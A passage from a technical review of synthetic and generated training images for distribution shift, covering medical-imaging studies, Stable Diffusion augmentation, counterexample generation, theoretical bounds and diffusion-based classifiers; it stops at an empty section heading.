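$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat p}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

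Ktena and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on validation data. It was 0.5 for tissue, 0.25 for skin and 0 for X-rays, so the final X-ray classifier trained only on synthetic images.

In a 2023 preprint with the same title, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues use toy problems to show why mixing real and synthetic data can help. If a condition affects 20% of patients, a sample of six will contain no cases 26% of the time. If a generator produces the condition half the time, combining 60% real data from such a sample with 40% synthetic data brings the share of cases back to 20%. In their simulations, the benefit shrinks as the real sample grows.

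Their theory assumes that only the group proportions change between training and use. That assumption fits a shortage of male patients but not a new scanner, so only the experiments support using the method at new hospitals.

### Which data came from the test populations

| Task | Labelled training data | Extra unlabelled data for the generator | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | 302,436 patches from three hospitals | 1.8 million patches from the same three | 85,054 patches from another hospital |
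| Chest X-rays | 201,055 images from CheXpert | None | 17,723 images from ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset |
| Skin | Part of a set of 16,530 cases from Hawaii and California | Images from the US, Australia and Colombia | Images from Australia and Colombia |

The X-ray experiment is the clearest test of generalisation to a new hospital, because neither the generator nor the classifier used any data from the NIH dataset. The researchers also trained the tissue models without data from the test hospital, but chose among them using labelled patches from a fourth hospital.

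The skin test is closer to domain adaptation, in which a method may use unlabelled data from the place where it will be used. The Australian dataset has 6,639 images and the evaluation used the same number, so the generator's training data may have included the test images, without their labels. A hospital could do the same with its own unlabelled images, but the result doesn't show how well the method would work without any data from the new site.

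### Gains over different baselines

For tissue, the preprint reports a gain of 7.7 percentage points in accuracy over the baseline at the test hospital. The journal article instead reports relative gains of 48.5% over a model without augmentation and 3.2% over one trained with random colour changes. The 7.7 points and the 48.5% can't describe the same comparison, because the baseline accuracy would then be 16%, and guessing scores 50% on this balanced test.

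The smaller figure in the journal is more informative. If both gains are relative, colour changes alone improved accuracy by about 44%, and synthetic images added little more. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so varying the colours addresses much of the shift directly, as random filters did for digits. The best method applied colour changes to the synthetic images as well.

Synthetic images helped more when labels were scarce. On the training hospitals, a model trained with synthetic images matched a baseline with 1,000 labelled patches using only 1 to 10 from each of two hospitals. However, all of the third hospital's labels were kept, and the generator still had the 1.8 million unlabelled patches.

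For X-rays, the measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Average AUC across five conditions on the NIH images rose by 5.2% in relative terms, for example from 0.700 to 0.736. AUC rose by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but hardly at all for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The difference in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%, or 0.031, which implies a fall from about 0.070 to 0.039.

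For skin images, the main measure was high-risk sensitivity, the share of dangerous conditions that the model identifies. The largest gains came after the researchers removed most men from the training set, leaving 8,972 women and 115 men. Conditioning the generator on diagnosis and sex then raised sensitivity by 27.3% on the American test set and 63.5% on the Australian one. These gains are relative too, so a rise from 40% to about 65% would be a 63.5% gain. On the Australian set, the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. The absolute reduction reported in the journal was 0.044, which implies that the gap fell from about 0.051 to 0.007.

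The skin figures come from one artificially skewed training set. When the training set included 1,157 men, adding synthetic images slightly lowered performance on the American data. The preprint lists four high-risk conditions, including urticaria (hives), and the journal version lists three, but both report the same percentages, so it is unclear which conditions the published gains cover.

### Explanations and their tests

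Ktena and colleagues suggest that synthetic images make the classifier rely less on features specific to one place. To test this, they measured the distance between the classifier's features for different datasets. On average, this distance was 18.6% smaller with synthetic images than with standard augmentation.

Closer features alone don't explain the gain. In the preprint, RandAugment, which applies random edits such as rotations and contrast changes, brought the datasets even closer together than synthetic images did, but it didn't improve high-risk sensitivity on the Australian images. The distance between the training and OOD data was 0.78 with standard augmentation, 0.63 with synthetic images and 0.47 with RandAugment. Ktena and colleagues suspect that RandAugment removes some features specific to a place but leaves the model dependent on other spurious correlations.

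The researchers also suggest that the generator produces unusually clear examples of each disease. Dermatologists had confidently identified melanoma in only five of more than 15,000 training images, but the generator could produce any number of typical-looking cases. The researchers didn't test this explanation by varying how typical the synthetic images were.

In a more direct test, removing the synthetic images of the four most common skin conditions improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between the sexes in most settings. It usually helped more than giving extra weight to real images from small groups. The main benefit therefore seems to come from extra examples of less common conditions, as the toy problems would also suggest.

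### Chest X-rays from five institutions

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more broadly in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator trained on web images, to X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. Each prompt gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's findings. The researchers then generated 565,154 images by combining each report with both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.

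They compared mixing these images with 66,000 real ones against pretraining the classifier on the synthetic images and then fine-tuning it on the real ones. The table gives average AUC.

| Test data | Real images only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (training hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
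| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing did not improve performance at the training hospital, but it gave a relative gain of 4% to 5% on three of the four outside datasets, close to the 5.2% that Ktena and colleagues found. Pretraining did at least as well on every dataset. The generator and the classifier used data from the same hospital, so extra real X-rays don't explain the improvement, though Stable Diffusion's earlier training and the text of the reports may have contributed.

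Moroianu and colleagues measured fairness as the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served groups, defined by sex and either age or race. Pretraining barely changed this gap at the training hospital and reduced it by an average of 16% elsewhere, but on PadChest the gap grew from 0.295 to 0.315. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that fairness on the training distribution doesn't carry over to new settings. A hospital would therefore need to measure the gap on its own patients.

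### A small real dataset and a large synthetic one

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, also found that the order of training matters. Their classifier detected COVID-19 in slices from chest CT scans. They divided patients into ten groups by sex and age and scored the classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

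| Training data | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real slices balanced by diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

When real slices were scarce, mixing them with synthetic ones did worse than training on all the real data, while pretraining on synthetic slices did much better for the worst group. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that synthetic slices outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1 in the mixture, so the real ones could hardly correct the generator's errors. The balance of patients in the synthetic slices also mattered. When it matched that of the real data, pretraining gave lower average scores than using real data alone, however many real slices the model trained on afterwards.

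Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result as a hundredfold reduction in the real data needed, but their generator had trained on 62,829 labelled real slices from other patients. The paper's description of its data splits also implies that the classifiers were tested on these same slices. If so, the synthetic images carried labelled information about the test patients, and the gains may be greatly overstated. All the data came from one collection, so the experiment also did not test the classifiers on data from a new hospital.

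### Images that show the wrong disease

A generator can produce an image that doesn't match its label, and the classifier then learns from a mislabelled example. Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge 488 synthetic images of eight skin conditions. The dermatologists considered half of them good enough for a diagnosis. On those images, their first diagnosis matched the intended one 56% of the time, compared with 54% agreement among dermatologists on real images. The usable images therefore seem about as recognisable as real ones, but the method doesn't remove the unusable ones.

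Moroianu and colleagues filtered their X-rays only by sex, age and race, not by disease. They discarded 9.4% of the prompts after repeated failures, nearly always because a classifier didn't recognise the intended race. Existing classifiers detected the intended diseases with an AUC of 0.81 on synthetic images, compared with 0.88 on real ones.

Control over patient attributes can also be weak. In the CT study, a separate classifier identified the intended age group in 33% to 37% of synthetic slices, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five groups. Prompting for equal numbers of images from each age group may therefore not produce a dataset balanced by the ages shown.

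Specialists can often recognise synthetic scans. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists working alone correctly identified 74% of synthetic X-rays, and when they voted, they distinguished real from synthetic with 96.7% accuracy. An artificial-looking image can still show the right disease, but visible artefacts become a problem if they are more common with some labels than others. The skin experiments carry this risk because their synthetic images excluded the four most common conditions, so any artefact of the generator would be a spurious sign of a rarer disease.

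Manual review can remove the worst errors. *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025) excluded scans with gross anatomical abnormalities by hand, but warns that some may remain in the published dataset. Reviewing half a million images this way would be difficult.

### Copies of real patients

Diffusion models can reproduce training images, which threatens patients' privacy and defeats the purpose of augmentation, because copies add no variety. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models leaked 59% of a small set of angiography images and 33% of a larger set of knee scans. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a study that detected memorisation in about 37% of patient scans across CT, MRI and X-ray models.

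According to *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026), the main privacy risk factors are duplicated images, long training and text that is specific to one image. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) adds another, the traces that de-identification leaves in chest X-ray prompts. Both text-related risks could affect generators trained on radiology reports.

It is hard to rule out that synthetic images are copies of real ones. Ktena and colleagues showed the real images closest to their synthetic melanomas by pixel distance, but this comparison can miss a copy shifted by a few pixels. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* therefore compares image features as well. Even a thorough search can miss memorised details, and Ktena and colleagues list memorisation of rare conditions as one of the unsolved problems.

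### Rare diseases and the alternatives to synthesis

Synthetic images are most attractive for rare diseases, but the generator also has the fewest examples of these to learn from. Ktena and colleagues had fewer than 50 melanoma images. Results for other rare conditions are mixed:

- In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), which concerns the recognition of rare diseases from faces, synthetic images raised one model's accuracy from 68.8% to 74.3%. The researchers found no copies of the test images, but they note that this doesn't establish independence from the generator's original training data.
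- *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) compared purely synthetic with purely real training for rare childhood diseases. Synthetic images did better with one network (13.3% against 9.9%) and worse with another (11.5% against 15.9%), and all these accuracies are too low for clinical use.
- *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) varied the ratio of real to synthetic images from 1:1 to 1:10 in a task with several categories of trauma. More synthetic images didn't reliably help, and results differed greatly between categories.

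Generator quality matters more for tasks that depend on finer detail. *CheXGenBench* (2025) added up to 40,000 synthetic chest X-rays to real training sets. A high-quality generator kept improving both disease classification and segmentation (outlining structures in the image). With a low-quality generator, classification gains levelled off, and segmentation stagnated or got worse.

Synthetic images should also be compared with simpler methods. Oversampling, which shows the classifier real images from the smaller group more often, slightly improved fairness and performance in the skin experiments, but less than synthetic images did. Ktena and colleagues didn't test group DRO, although it had done well on CheXpert in SubpopBench. The bone-scan study made a stricter comparison by using standard augmentation and oversampling in every experiment, and still reported better generalisation with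 synthetic images. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their method with real data balanced by diagnosis but not by age or sex, so they didn't show that synthetic balancing works better than equivalent reweighting of real patients.

Labelled images from the new hospital would be the most direct remedy, and none of these studies shows that synthetic images can replace them. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), adding synthetic embryo images to a real dataset improved classification, but replacing 40% of the real images with synthetic ones significantly reduced accuracy in three of six settings.

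## Text-to-image models as a source of training data

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the generator that Moroianu and colleagues adapted to chest X-rays, learned from billions of captioned web images. It can show everyday objects in many styles and places without further training, so a developer who has only photographs of elephants can generate sketches of elephants and train a model on both.

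*Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tested generated images as training data against changes of style and setting and against spurious correlations. The images usually raised accuracy, sometimes by a lot. But the generator may have learned from web images that resemble the test data, and in several tests real images from the generator's training set worked as well as the generated ones or better.

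### Changing the setting but not the label

Yuan and colleagues treat an image $x$ as the product of its label $y$ and an environment $c$, such as the background, lighting or drawing style. In training data the two often go together, as cows do with grass. An intervention sets the environment independently of the label:

$$\sum_c p(x\mid y,c)\,p(c\mid y)\,p(y)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_c p(x\mid y,c)\,q(c)\,p(y)$$

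The left side describes the images as collected, and the right side describes images whose environments follow a distribution $q(c)$ that the developer chooses. Photographing cows in every environment would be impractical, so the developer uses samples from the generator to approximate samples from $p(x\mid y,c)$. The approximation fails if the generator changes the animal along with the background, or draws grass under cows regardless of the prompt.

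Ordinary augmentation also approximates interventions, but someone has to program each one. Rotating an image is valid only if orientation doesn't affect the label, which is false for digits, since an upside-down 6 is a 9. No simple operation on pixels turns a cartoon into a photograph. With a text-to-image model, the developer only has to describe the change.

Yuan and colleagues compared four ways of making the images with Stable Diffusion:

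- Generation from text uses only a prompt, such as "a sketch of an elephant".
- SDEdit adds noise to a real image, then removes it while a prompt steers the result.
- ControlNet extracts the edges of a real image and makes the new image follow them.
- InstructPix2Pix is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to carry out editing instructions.

### Training on a single style

In the first tests, the researchers trained a classifier on one domain and measured its accuracy on the others. PACS and DomainNet contain images in different artistic styles, Office-Home contains objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and NICO++ contains photographs in settings such as grass, water and dim light. The researchers generated three to five new images for each real one, then trained a ResNet-50 on both in the ordinary way. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all choices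 of training domain. The last row uses real web images found with the same prompts.

| Added training images | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Best of ten older augmentation methods | 68.9 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 66.8 | 62.3 | 70.3 | 27.7 |
| ControlNet | 74.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 30.0 |
| SDEdit | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 |
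| Generated from text | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| Retrieved from the web | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

Generating images from text did at least as well as editing existing ones on every dataset, perhaps because the original image constrains an edit too much. Accuracy rose most when the real training images were DomainNet's quick drawings, from 6.9% to 48.4% on the other five styles. The classifier may have learned mostly from the generated images, since they covered those five styles.

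The gain on NICO++ was under two points. Prompts written by a language model raised SDEdit's score there to 73.7%, but on PACS they did no better than the simplest prompts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that domain names such as "outdoor" are too vague to make good prompts by themselves.

All these prompts named the test domains, which a developer facing an unknown domain couldn't do. Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the SDEdit tests without generating any images in the test style. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.4% to 76.0% on PACS and from 71.1% to 70.9% on NICO++. But on PACS, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.5%, just below the best older method, when the real images were photographs, and rose from 73.8% to 80.6% when they were sketches.

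With a stronger classifier, the 198-million-parameter ConvNeXt-L, SDEdit's lead over the best older method on PACS shrank from 7.5 points to 4.5 (84.8% against 80.3%). SDEdit also did worse than hand-programmed augmentations on images with blur, noise and similar distortions, which are easy to program.

### Breaking spurious correlations

To counter spurious correlations, Yuan and colleagues wrote prompts that varied the misleading feature. One test used part of CelebA, where hair colour was linked to gender in training and the link was reversed in testing. ERM's accuracy fell from 99.4% on ordinary test images to 77.2% on the reversed ones. Training with images generated from text raised accuracy on the reversed images to 90.0%, compared with 82.0% for the best older method. ControlNet reached 89.3%, probably because it could change the hair colour while keeping the outline of the face.

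Another test used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 72.5% matched the texture under ERM, 59.3% under the best older method and 51.2% with training images generated from text.

Accuracy fell by 12.5 points when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. Training on images generated from text halved this gap to 6.2 points, but the result is less impressive than it appears because accuracy fell on both kinds of image, from 86.0% to 75.8% with matching backgrounds and from 73.5% to 69.6% with random ones. InstructPix2Pix reduced the gap less, to 9.3 points, but raised accuracy on random backgrounds to 78.9%. PixMix, an older method that blends training images with fractals, raised it slightly more, to 79.8%.

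### Mixing real and generated images on ImageNet

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, tried the approach on a larger scale. They used Stable Diffusion to make 1.3 million images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as many as in the real training set, and trained classifiers from scratch. They tested the classifiers on sketches, other artistic renditions, ImageNet-V2 (new photographs chosen to resemble the originals) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and places). The table gives the percentage accuracy of one network, a ResNeXt-50.

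| Training data | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Generated | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Real and generated | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
| Real and generated, fine-tuned generator | 78.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 37.5 |

Adding generated images raised accuracy on sketches and renditions by 14 to 15 points but slightly lowered it on the two sets of photographs. Over all five networks tested, ObjectNet accuracy rose by about one point. The pattern reflects the prompts, which came from 80 templates, including some for sketches and renditions.

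The classifier trained only on generated images performed poorly, yet its effective robustness averaged 35.6 points, compared with 8.6 for the one trained on the mixture. Its ImageNet accuracy was so low that the OOD accuracy predicted by the trend line was also very low, and the classifier easily exceeded it. Effective robustness can therefore be higher for a model that is less accurate on every test.

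Bansal and Grover also compared generators on a 100-class version of the task. Images from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet left accuracy on sketches almost unchanged, at 27.9% compared with 28.4% for real images alone, while images from Stable Diffusion raised it to 48.4%. The gain on sketches therefore seems to depend on the broader data used to train Stable Diffusion. But DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through networks with altered weights, achieved most of this gain without a text-to-image model, reaching 45.2%.

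Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ImageNet made its images more like the real training data, which removed most of the gain on sketches and all of it on renditions. A generator that closely imitates the training set helps less under distribution shift.

### Translating images between training domains

When the training data already cover several domains, a generator can translate images between them. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make a version of every training image in each training domain, including the image's own. For domains that are hard to describe in words, such as hospitals, the method can blend an image with one of the same class from another domain. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the real and generated images.

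A workshop version of the work, *Leveraging Generative Foundation Models for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues, 2024), reports that ERM with generated images averaged 66.6% accuracy over PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, compared with 65.6% for the best specialised algorithm and 64.3% for ERM alone. These results follow the DomainBed protocol, with hyperparameters chosen on the training domains. A variant that also had a description of the test domain reached 68.4%.

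The method doesn't always lead. On Office-Home, it scored 68.2% without that description, while CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, scored 68.7%. DomainNet needed more than four million generated images, so Hemati and colleagues did only one run there, with default hyperparameters. Only this method used the outside generator in the comparison, but other algorithms could train on the same images, so the result provides little evidence about whether ERM is the better objective.

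Translation between domains accounts for only part of the gain. On PACS, ERM reached 85.5%, adding new images in each picture's own style raised this to 87.5%, and translating between styles raised it to 88.5%. The last increase is not much larger than the variation between runs.

### Counterexamples to a classifier's shortcuts

A developer who writes prompts must already suspect which feature is misleading. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, instead uses the classifier to find that feature. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Its diffusion model works without text prompts. Each round has four steps:

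1. Alter a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Have a teacher, such as a human expert, judge whether the true label has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

In one test, a copyright tag appeared mostly on pictures of smiling people. At first, the alterations changed the tag but not the expression, which revealed that the model was using the tag as a shortcut. After retraining, they changed the expression instead.

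The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups, in per cent. The first four tasks used 1,000 images each and a very strong spurious correlation. In the last task, the classifier must judge the stage of ovarian follicles by their cells rather than their size, which usually predicts the stage.

| Task | Original classifier | Random variation by diffusion | Group DRO | DFR | Generated counterexamples |
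|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

Counterexamples did better than group DRO and DFR on every task, though an explanation-based method did even better on tumour tissue, with 81.3%. Random variation with the same diffusion model had no effect on three of the tasks, so the benefit depends on targeting the classifier's errors. Counterexamples also work when the training set contains no minority examples, in which case DFR can't be applied.

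These tests favour the new method in two ways. With so few images, group DRO and DFR have very few minority examples to learn from, and the tests measure average group accuracy, whereas group DRO optimises worst-group accuracy. Group DRO and DFR did receive perfect group labels, but in most experiments the teacher was a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a developer with such data could train on it directly. Bender and colleagues showed that a human teacher can work, but only on the synthetic squares and with a weaker correlation.

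### Does the generator add anything to its own training data?

The main objection to text-to-image augmentation is the one already raised about CLIP, that the test domain may not be new to the model. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's output learns indirectly from the sketches, cartoons and paintings in the generator's training data. Yuan and colleagues left "sketch" out of their prompts, but the generator had still been trained on sketches. Older augmentation methods don't draw on this extra data, so outperforming them doesn't show that generation itself is useful.

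A search for near-duplicates by Hemati and colleagues adds to the concern. They compared generated and real images in CLIP's feature space and found that some generated images closely matched images in the test domain, more often when the prompts described that domain. They take this as a sign that the method fills the gap between domains, but it also means that the classifier trained on images close to the test data.

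Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, base a stricter comparison of generated and real images on the data processing inequality, which implies that processing data can't add information about its source. Stable Diffusion's images therefore can't contain more information about LAION-2B, its training set of two billion captioned images, than LAION-2B itself. Earlier studies had often compared generated images of the target classes with unselected real ones. Geng and colleagues instead searched LAION-2B for real images of the target classes, using captions or CLIP similarity, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on either these or generated images.

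Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks, with the clearest advantage in recognising types of aircraft. To measure how useful the model's features were for that task, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to them on the task's own training set. The classifier's accuracy was 64.9% before the model was fine-tuned, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

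To find out why, Geng and colleagues passed retrieved images through Stable Diffusion, which added its visual artefacts while keeping most of the content. Even slight processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, so artefacts are part of the problem. But heavily processed real images still beat fully generated ones, which suggests that content matters too. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated aircraft often had the wrong number or arrangement of engines.

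The study measured ordinary accuracy and left robustness to later work. Geng and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which adding retrieved images to a small part of ImageNet worked better than adding generated ones. With the full ImageNet, the two worked equally well.

Yuan and colleagues tested retrieval under distribution shift. Retrieval beat every generation method on Office-Home and nearly matched generation from text on PACS, but was almost 10 points behind on DomainNet. They also conclude that retrieval is worse than most generation methods at breaking spurious correlations, but their figures support this only for CelebA, where retrieval scored 77.9% on the reversed test images, hardly better than ERM. On the background and texture measures, it came a close second to generation from text.

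The data processing inequality limits how much information the images contain but not how easily a classifier can learn from them, so it doesn't settle the question. A generator may also combine an object and a setting that rarely appear together in its training data, which is what an intervention requires. Geng and colleagues recommend generating such missing combinations. The CelebA result is consistent with this advantage, but it may also reflect a poor search, since the web has many pictures of blond men.

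Retrieval isn't always possible either. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it needs over 200 terabytes of storage, compared with about 8 gigabytes for the generator. Companies often keep their training data secret, and general web data may lack the right images. Geng and colleagues cite a medical study in which a generator adapted to real medical images was more useful than medical images retrieved from LAION.

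These comparisons used early versions of Stable Diffusion, which Geng and colleagues describe as the only modern text-to-image models whose training data were public at the time. A newer generator that draws engines correctly would remove one disadvantage, but researchers can't repeat the comparison with a generator whose training data aren't public.

### When more images outweigh worse ones

Generated images increase the amount of training data but come from a slightly wrong distribution. Zheng, Wu and Li, in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, analyse this trade-off. They bound the generalisation error, the gap between a classifier's loss on new data and on its training data. With $m_S$ real and $m_G$ generated examples, and a loss of at most $M$, the bound has the form

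$$\text{generalisation error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{m_G}{m_S+m_G}\,M\,D_{TV}(D,D_G)\ +\ \text{sampling error on the mixture}$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true distribution $D$ and the generator's distribution $D_G$ assign to the same event. Generating more images shrinks the sampling error but raises the first term towards $M\,D_{TV}(D,D_G)$.

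For $m$ real examples, augmentation speeds up learning if $D_{TV}$ shrinks faster than the larger of $1/\sqrt m$ and $\beta_m\log m$, where $\beta_m$ is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss. As a rough illustration, suppose $M$ is 1, $D_{TV}$ is 0.05 and the sampling error without augmentation is about $1/\sqrt m$. With 100 real examples the sampling error is 0.1, so generated data could help, but with 10,000 it is only 0.01, and the generator's error would outweigh the gain.

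Zheng and colleagues prove that the condition fails for a simple Gaussian model and for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. Even when it fails, augmentation with generated data can reduce the error by a constant factor if the training set is small and the classifier overfits badly. In their experiments, GANs helped a lot in that situation, but when standard augmentation was also used, they brought no clear benefit and sometimes did harm. Diffusion models looked more promising.

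Hemati and colleagues found a similar pattern. Generating four times as many PACS images raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.9% for a randomly initialised network, but only from 87.0% to 88.4% for a pretrained one.

The theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution and that the generator learned only from the training set. Neither holds for Stable Diffusion under a shift, but a standard inequality extends the reasoning. Let $P$ be the real training distribution, $G$ the generator's, $T$ the target and $\lambda$ the share of generated images. For a loss between 0 and $M$,

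$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[\ell]+M\big[(1-\lambda)\,D_{TV}(T,P)+\lambda\,D_{TV}(T,G)\big]$$

A larger share of generated images shrinks the bracket only if those images are closer to the target than the real training images are. Bansal and Grover's measurements are consistent with this. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their features in a neural network. Generated images were closer than real ones to the sketches (210 against 248) and the renditions (190 against 225), where accuracy rose, and further from ImageNet-V2 (223 against 179) and ObjectNet (255 against 224), where it rose little or fell.

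### Wrong labels, limited variety and filtering

As with synthetic medical images, a generated picture may not match its label. Bender and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by using a teacher that accepted or rejected counterexamples at random. After one round, the classifier for synthetic squares did no better than guessing.

Generated images help less when they lack variety, even if their labels are right. In Bansal and Grover's 100-class test, accuracy on sketches was 35.7% when every prompt was "a photo of a" followed by the class name, 46.3% with "a rendition of a" and 48.4% with all 80 templates. Choosing a suitable style for the prompt therefore raised accuracy more than adding dozens of others.

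Filtering with CLIP is a common remedy for bad images. Yuan and colleagues ranked images by how well they matched both the class and the intended style, then discarded the worst 10%, 25% or 50%. None of these thresholds helped consistently. Among eight of the lowest-ranked dog "cartoons", five looked like photographs. Such images have the wrong style but the right label, which may be why removing them made little difference.

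CLIP can also miss errors in detail. Geng and colleagues kept only the 30% of images that CLIP scored as the best matches for their class names, but some of the remaining aircraft had the wrong engines. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so the two models may share some mistakes. In Bansal and Grover's tests, a network trained on real ImageNet photographs scored 79.3% on real images and 55.9% on generated ones, while CLIP without fine-tuning scored 68.3% on real images and 71.9% on generated ones. CLIP may therefore give high scores to images that match the generator's version of a class better than they match the real object.

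## Classifying with a generative model

A generative model can also act as the classifier, by comparing how probable an input is under each label. Researchers disagree about whether this protects against spurious correlations. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) found that generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones under distribution shift on five datasets. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found that they did worse on text. Both papers tested CivilComments and got opposite results.

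### From probabilities to a label

By Bayes' rule, the most probable label for an input $x$ is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Suppose a language model gives a comment a probability of $10^{-20}$ if it is toxic and $4\times10^{-21}$ if it isn't. The comment is 2.5 times as probable under the toxic label. But if only 11% of comments are toxic, multiplying by the label probability $p(y)$ gives $1.1\times10^{-21}$ for toxic and about $3.6\times10^{-21}$ for non-toxic, so the classifier predicts "non-toxic". Many generative classifiers leave out $p(y)$, which treats all labels as equally common, and would predict "toxic" here.

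Generative classifiers are older than deep learning. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early theory found that, in simple linear settings, generative classifiers need less data than discriminative ones but have a higher error once data are plentiful. They fell out of favour because $p(x\mid y)$ is hard to model for images and text, but better generators have revived interest in them.

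A diffusion model can't compute $p(x\mid y)$ exactly, but its error in predicting noise gives an approximate bound on it. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into an algorithm called Diffusion Classifier:

1. Draw a noise level $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the noise into the image: $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains.
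2. For each label $y$, let the model predict the noise from $x_t$ and $y$, and record the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)\|^2$.
3. Repeat this with many other draws of $t$ and $\epsilon$.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The classifier must score every label on the same draws, because the error varies far more between draws than between labels. For example, the right and wrong labels might have errors of 0.50 and 0.52 on one draw, and 0.80 and 0.82 on another. The right label has the lower error on both draws. But if the classifier scored the right label only on the harder draw and the wrong label only on the easier one, it would compare 0.80 with 0.52 and choose the wrong label.

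For text, Li and colleagues put a label token at the start of each comment and train a language model in the usual way. To classify a new comment, they try each label token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the words that follow. The sum is exactly the model's $\log p(x\mid y)$, and computing it takes only one pass through the network per label.

A generative model can classify well even if it generates poorly, because classification depends only on the comparison between labels. Partway through training on CelebA, a diffusion model had a class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 90% while still producing faces with obvious flaws.

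### Results on five datasets

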